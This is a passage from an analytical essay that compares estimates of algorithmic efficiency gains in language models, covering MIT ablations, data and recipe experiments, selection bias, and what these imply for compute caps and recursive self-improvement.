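The excess may also be smaller than it looks. The 1.33× comes from power laws fitted to models of many sizes, but Gundlach and colleagues mention in a footnote that individual training curves give 2.7×. If the separate ablations also rely on individual curves, as the footnote suggests, then it is fairer to compare 3.55× with 2.7×, and the product is only about 30% too high.

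They explain the excess with an analogy. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. If someone tested old parts one at a time in a modern car, the drop in performance from each would reflect both its age and its poor fit with the other parts. Optimizers also depend on the model they are used with. Adam makes transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

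Multiplying the separate gains can overstate or understate the total, depending on how the changes interact and whether each is tested by removing it from the new model or adding it to the old one. Suppose two changes do nothing separately but double efficiency together. Removing either one from the new model loses the whole 2×, so the removals multiply to 4×. Adding either one to the old model gains nothing, so the additions multiply to 1×. If the two changes instead solve the same problem, so that either one alone gives the full 2×, the additions multiply to 4× and the removals to 1×.

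In the MIT ablations, researchers removed components, whereas most of the evidence on mixture-of-experts (MoE) and data comes from studies that added one thing and kept everything else the same. The ablations are therefore a reason not to assume that multiplying the literature-based estimates gives the right total, but they don't show that the total is too high.

### New data and new model recipes together

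Patel and Han's experiment is more relevant here because it measures the effect of newer data as well as newer model recipes. They found gains of 12.0× from data and 3.7× from model recipes, which multiply to 44×. But when they changed both together, efficiency improved by only about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year. One standard deviation either way on the yearly rate gives a six-year gain of 11× to 20×.

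If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 dataset and the 2019 recipe, they overlap a lot. A developer who already had the 2025 dataset would gain only about another 1.25× from the 2025 recipe. A developer who already had the 2025 recipe would gain about 4× from the 2025 dataset, which is much closer than 12× to the MIT figure of 3×.

This seems to conflict with Patel and Han's statement that the two gains are mostly independent. They base it on benchmark scores for all 49 combinations of seven datasets and seven recipes, with one training run of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per combination. The sum of one number for the dataset and one for the recipe accounts for 88% of the variation in those scores.

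When gains in benchmark score add up, the equivalent gains in compute multiply only if every combination of data and recipe improves equally fast with compute. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 4 points, that new data adds 4 points at a given budget, and that a new recipe adds 2. The data then has a compute gain of 10× and the recipe a gain of 3.2×. Together they add 6 points. If the combined model also improves by 4 points per tenfold increase, its gain is 32×, the product of the two. But if it improves by 5 points, cutting its compute by 16× is enough to lose those 6 points, so its gain is only 16×. The scores add up in both cases, so a grid of scores at one compute budget isn't enough to tell them apart.

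The remaining 12% of the variation could also matter, because the total depends on the newest dataset and the newest recipe used together. Besides noise, that 12% includes any tendency for the two to add less in combination than their separate gains would imply.

### Recomputing the MIT total

The main MIT total of 3,360× already accounts for overlap among the four transformer refinements, because Gundlach and colleagues scale the refinements' combined gain down to what they measured. They multiply by the full 2× for MoE. The table shows how the total changes with other figures from the literature and from later experiments.

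| Figures used | Total | Compared with 22,000× |
|---|---|---|
| MoE 2× (as published) | 3,360× | Low by a factor of 6.5 |
| MoE 3× | 5,000× | Low by a factor of 4.4 |
| MoE 7× | 11,800× | Low by a factor of 1.9 |
| MoE 2×, tokenizers 1.68×, data 3× | 16,900× | Low by a factor of 1.3 |
| MoE 2×, data 12× | 40,300× | High by a factor of 1.8 |
| MoE 7×, tokenizers 1.68×, data 3× | 59,300× | High by a factor of 2.7 |

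The 3× for MoE is the better guess for 2023, and the 12× for data runs past that year.

Including the two excluded figures nearly closes the gap, but this doesn't confirm either of them. Any two gains that multiply to 5 would have the same effect, including no gain from tokenizers and 5× from data. If the added gains overlapped with the rest as much as Patel and Han's two gains overlap with each other, the 16,900× would fall to about 5,600×, and most of the gap would return.

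The figures also measure different things. The 2× for MoE comes from comparing losses, the 3× for data from comparing benchmark scores, and the 1.68× for tokenizers from comparing the compute needed to process German words. No experiment could measure their product, because there is no single level of performance at which all three hold.

### How much room the extrapolation leaves

The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352×, the largest factor in the 3,360× total. This estimate depends on the difference between two fitted exponents, 0.093 and 0.067. Gundlach and colleagues varied that difference by 25% in either direction, changing one curve's slope but not its value at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had measurements. The total then ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

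If they instead keep the fitted coefficient fixed, which pivots the curve at 1 FLOP, the range is 17× to 2.16 million×. This range is less informative because the altered curves no longer match the losses measured in the experiments.

A 25% change is far larger than the statistical error of the fits, which is at most 0.001 on each exponent. But that error only describes LSTMs trained with these settings. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They accept that more extensive tuning might find LSTMs that scale better, which would lower the total.

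Making the exponent difference 25% larger changes the total by more than the 6.5× gap. A slightly worse exponent for LSTMs could therefore close the gap without any gain from tokenizers or data, while a slightly better one could allow for much larger gains than the literature suggests.

The total that the separate gains are meant to explain is even less certain. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the halving time implies a gain of about 7,400× over nine years, only 2.2 times the published MIT total. The ends of their confidence interval imply gains of about 190× and 17 million×. The MIT total is well inside that range, so there may be no gap to explain.

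Ho and colleagues also warn that they observed no gain as large as 22,000×, or even 10,000×, in their data. Observing one would require a recent model that used almost no compute to match an early model trained with a great deal, and early researchers were unlikely to have used that much. As a rough check, they looked at how quickly the compute needed to match three well-known models fell. The halving times were 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months. These results support rapid progress over a few years, but not the extrapolation over a longer period.

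### What perplexity on Wikipedia can register

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, so a gain can help explain the 22,000× only if it affects those predictions.

Much of the recent work on data probably doesn't lower perplexity, because it aims at benchmark scores. But adding the right text can lower it a lot. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text, while keeping the amount of training data the same, reduced perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. In their fit, loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power −1/20, so this improvement is equivalent to using about 60× more compute. Most of that gain must come from training on text similar to the test set, so it is much narrower than the 3× gain on varied benchmarks.

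They expect this to affect only a few of their models, such as GPT-2, which was trained before developers commonly included Wikipedia in training data. Still, it shows that the data gain in this measure could be much smaller or much larger than the figures from *DataComp-LM*.

Gradual tokenizer improvements were also unlikely to show up, because each benchmark had a typical vocabulary size: about 10,000 entries for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103.

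The change from whole words to subwords is an exception. Ho and colleagues report that it reduced perplexity by about 30% in one otherwise unchanged LSTM. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by about 10%, so this one change looks like more than three years of progress, or nearly 30× in compute. Part of the reduction may not be a real improvement, because perplexity per token also falls when tokens are shorter and easier to predict. The 1.68× figure can't be used to estimate the size of this effect.

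Even a correct figure for MoE may not belong in an explanation of the 22,000×, because too few of the models may have used it and the method could miss its savings. Of the 230 models that Ho and colleagues sorted by architecture, 127 weren't transformers, and most of those were recurrent networks. They took their formula from a scaling law for dense transformers, and they mention MoE as a design that might follow a different law, noting rumours that GPT-4 used it. They also used the parameter counts that papers reported. For an MoE model this is often the total, which would make its training compute look much larger than it was and could hide the saving altogether.

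The trend includes gains from models taking in much longer passages, which makes the next word easier to predict. The MIT total leaves these gains out, because all the MIT models read only 128 tokens at a time. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that longer contexts reduced loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. On a logarithmic scale, the 6.5× gap is about 19% of the 22,000× gain, so longer contexts could account for the whole gap.

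A target based on benchmarks would capture data gains better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides one. Epoch AI lists the paper's main estimate as 6× a year, with confidence intervals from 2× to 50× across model families. But the paper had too few suitable models to test whether the gain depends on scale, so its estimate can't replace the 22,000× in this comparison.

### Developers choose how much compute to use

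Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more basic objection to the historical estimate. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted assumes that everyone who publishes a model in the same year has equally good algorithms. But some developers have better algorithms than others, and developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how well their methods work.

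If developers with better algorithms also tend to use more data, their models do better for both reasons, but the formula attributes all of the improvement to data. It therefore overestimates how much data helps and underestimates algorithmic progress. If those developers tend to use less data, both errors are reversed.

Whitfill thinks either is possible. A company with good data engineers probably has good algorithms too. But a company whose algorithms are well ahead can release the best model without paying for a huge training run.

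Whitfill estimates the size of the error from the data exponent, which describes how quickly loss falls as data grows. Controlled experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give an exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found 0.04. The rate of progress in data efficiency is the yearly term in their formula divided by this exponent. Their yearly term is 0.036, so effective data grows about 2.5× a year with their exponent, but would grow only about 10% a year with an exponent of 0.37. Whitfill therefore suggests, as a first pass, that their estimate overstates the rate of progress about ninefold.

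A ninefold error in the rate changes the total by far more than ninefold. If only the data exponent changed, the gain over nine years would fall from thousands to about 4×. That can't be right, since going from the LSTM to the modern transformer gave 7.9× even in the tiny MIT models.

The two exponents also come from different formulas. Ho and colleagues' exponent is lower partly because their formula, unlike the experimental one, doesn't allow for irreducible loss. When they added an irreducible loss, they found similar exponents, but their data put that loss close to zero, so the test is largely inconclusive. They explain that most of their models fall in a range of compute where a steep scaling law and a shallow one look alike. Whitfill acknowledges that the results could differ for many reasons other than selection bias.

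He also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and publication years, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much he assumed algorithms vary between developers, but he confirmed that the bias can be large in either direction. Experiments avoid the problem because the researchers decide how much compute each algorithm gets.

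After updating the data, Epoch AI puts the historical estimate's interval at 1.5× to 64× a year, much wider than the original paper's. Over nine years, the lower rate compounds to 38× and the upper rate to about 1.8 × 10¹⁶×.

### A more modest tally

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an informal post by Byrnes, estimates only part of the historical total. It sets aside the transformer and the Chinchilla correction as two large, one-time improvements and multiplies the gains from other changes to the learning algorithm since 2018. It allows 3× for MoE, less than 1.5× for five other changes together, and 2× for tricks that the MIT study didn't test, such as the Muon optimizer. The product is about 9×, which the post rounds to a probable upper limit of 10×, or about 30% a year.

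The 1.5× includes tokenizers. As a check, the post cites a comparison in which GPT-2's tokenizer and a recent one differed by 0% to 15% in how compactly they encoded text. The tally excludes data and the methods that made long contexts practical.

The tally also multiplies its parts. It accounts for the overlap among the refinements that the MIT team reverted, but not for any overlap between those refinements, MoE and the untested tricks. Because the factors are guesses, the total is most useful for showing how few known changes there are to multiply.

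Byrnes argues that much of the historical trend doesn't come from new algorithms. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. If the transformers' advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold as models got bigger, a comparison with LSTMs would show a further tenfold gain from algorithms after 2018, even though nobody had invented a new one.

The method that Ho and colleagues used could in principle avoid this mistake, because their data includes small and large models from the same years. If later models did no better than earlier transformers of the same size, their formula should show no progress. But compute and algorithms improved together, which Ho and colleagues say makes their effects hard to separate.

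### What the totals imply for limits on compute

Some proposals to slow the development of dangerous AI would cap the compute used in any one training run. One of them, an international agreement discussed by Forethought, would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would match a run that uses 243 times as much compute today. The proposal therefore also calls for restricting research on algorithms, although it describes this as controversial and normally a bad idea.

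If most of the historical gain came from making models bigger, a cap would hold for longer. Using an earlier version of the MIT results, Forethought puts the gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400× if compute grows as it actually did, but only 155× if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute requirement halves about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. At the 13-month rate, five years of progress would bring a gain of about 25× rather than 243×. At the 30% a year in Byrnes's tally, the gain would be less than 4×.

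Gains from data weaken this argument. Patel and Han found their 12× gain in runs far below the proposed cap, and strict filtering works best when compute is limited. If data has contributed 12× rather than 3×, more progress could continue under a cap than the MIT decomposition suggests.

Scale-dependent gains have the opposite implication for plans that slow research but let compute grow. *AI 2040*, for example, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought argues that scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as runs get larger. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, so researchers would almost certainly have discovered its advantage before long.

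Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have raised efficiency only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give from hardware. They conclude that developers with the largest budgets gained far more. A limit on compute, whether from regulation or a shortage of chips or power, could therefore slow both the use of better algorithms and their discovery.

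### Could AI research speed itself up without more hardware?

The same totals matter for predictions that AI systems will improve their own algorithms faster and faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this as a loop: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

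- how much algorithmic progress follows from growth in research effort;
- how much a more capable AI adds to research effort;
- how much better algorithms raise capability.

For the first quantity, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They take 3× a year for algorithms from Ho and colleagues and assume 3× a year for research effort, which gives a ratio of 1. They put the third quantity at about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9%.

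The threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list MIT estimates of 2.5× a year for the largest models and 1.5× for small ones. If everything else stays the same, the first rate raises the threshold from 15% to about 18%, and the second raises it to more than 40%. Epoch AI's newsletter piece gives a best guess of 10× a year once post-training is included. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and the model would then imply that progress is already accelerating by itself.

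Scale-dependent gains also undermine the model's third quantity. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling training compute does. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail if the efficiency gain depends on compute.

The Epoch AI piece concludes that such an acceleration is less likely than its author used to think. Progress has been faster than older models assumed, which makes the acceleration more likely. But if much of that progress came from larger training runs, research effort contributed less to it, and AI researchers without more compute would achieve less. The author thinks limited compute may hold back work on data less, since AI systems could perhaps keep building better training tasks on the same hardware.

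Forethought suggests that scale-dependence could instead make acceleration more likely. If each new scale of compute makes different improvements possible, past progress at small scales is weak evidence of how many improvements remain to be found at larger ones. AI researchers with a fixed budget that allowed runs of 10³² FLOP might find many improvements that nobody could have detected at 10²⁷ FLOP.
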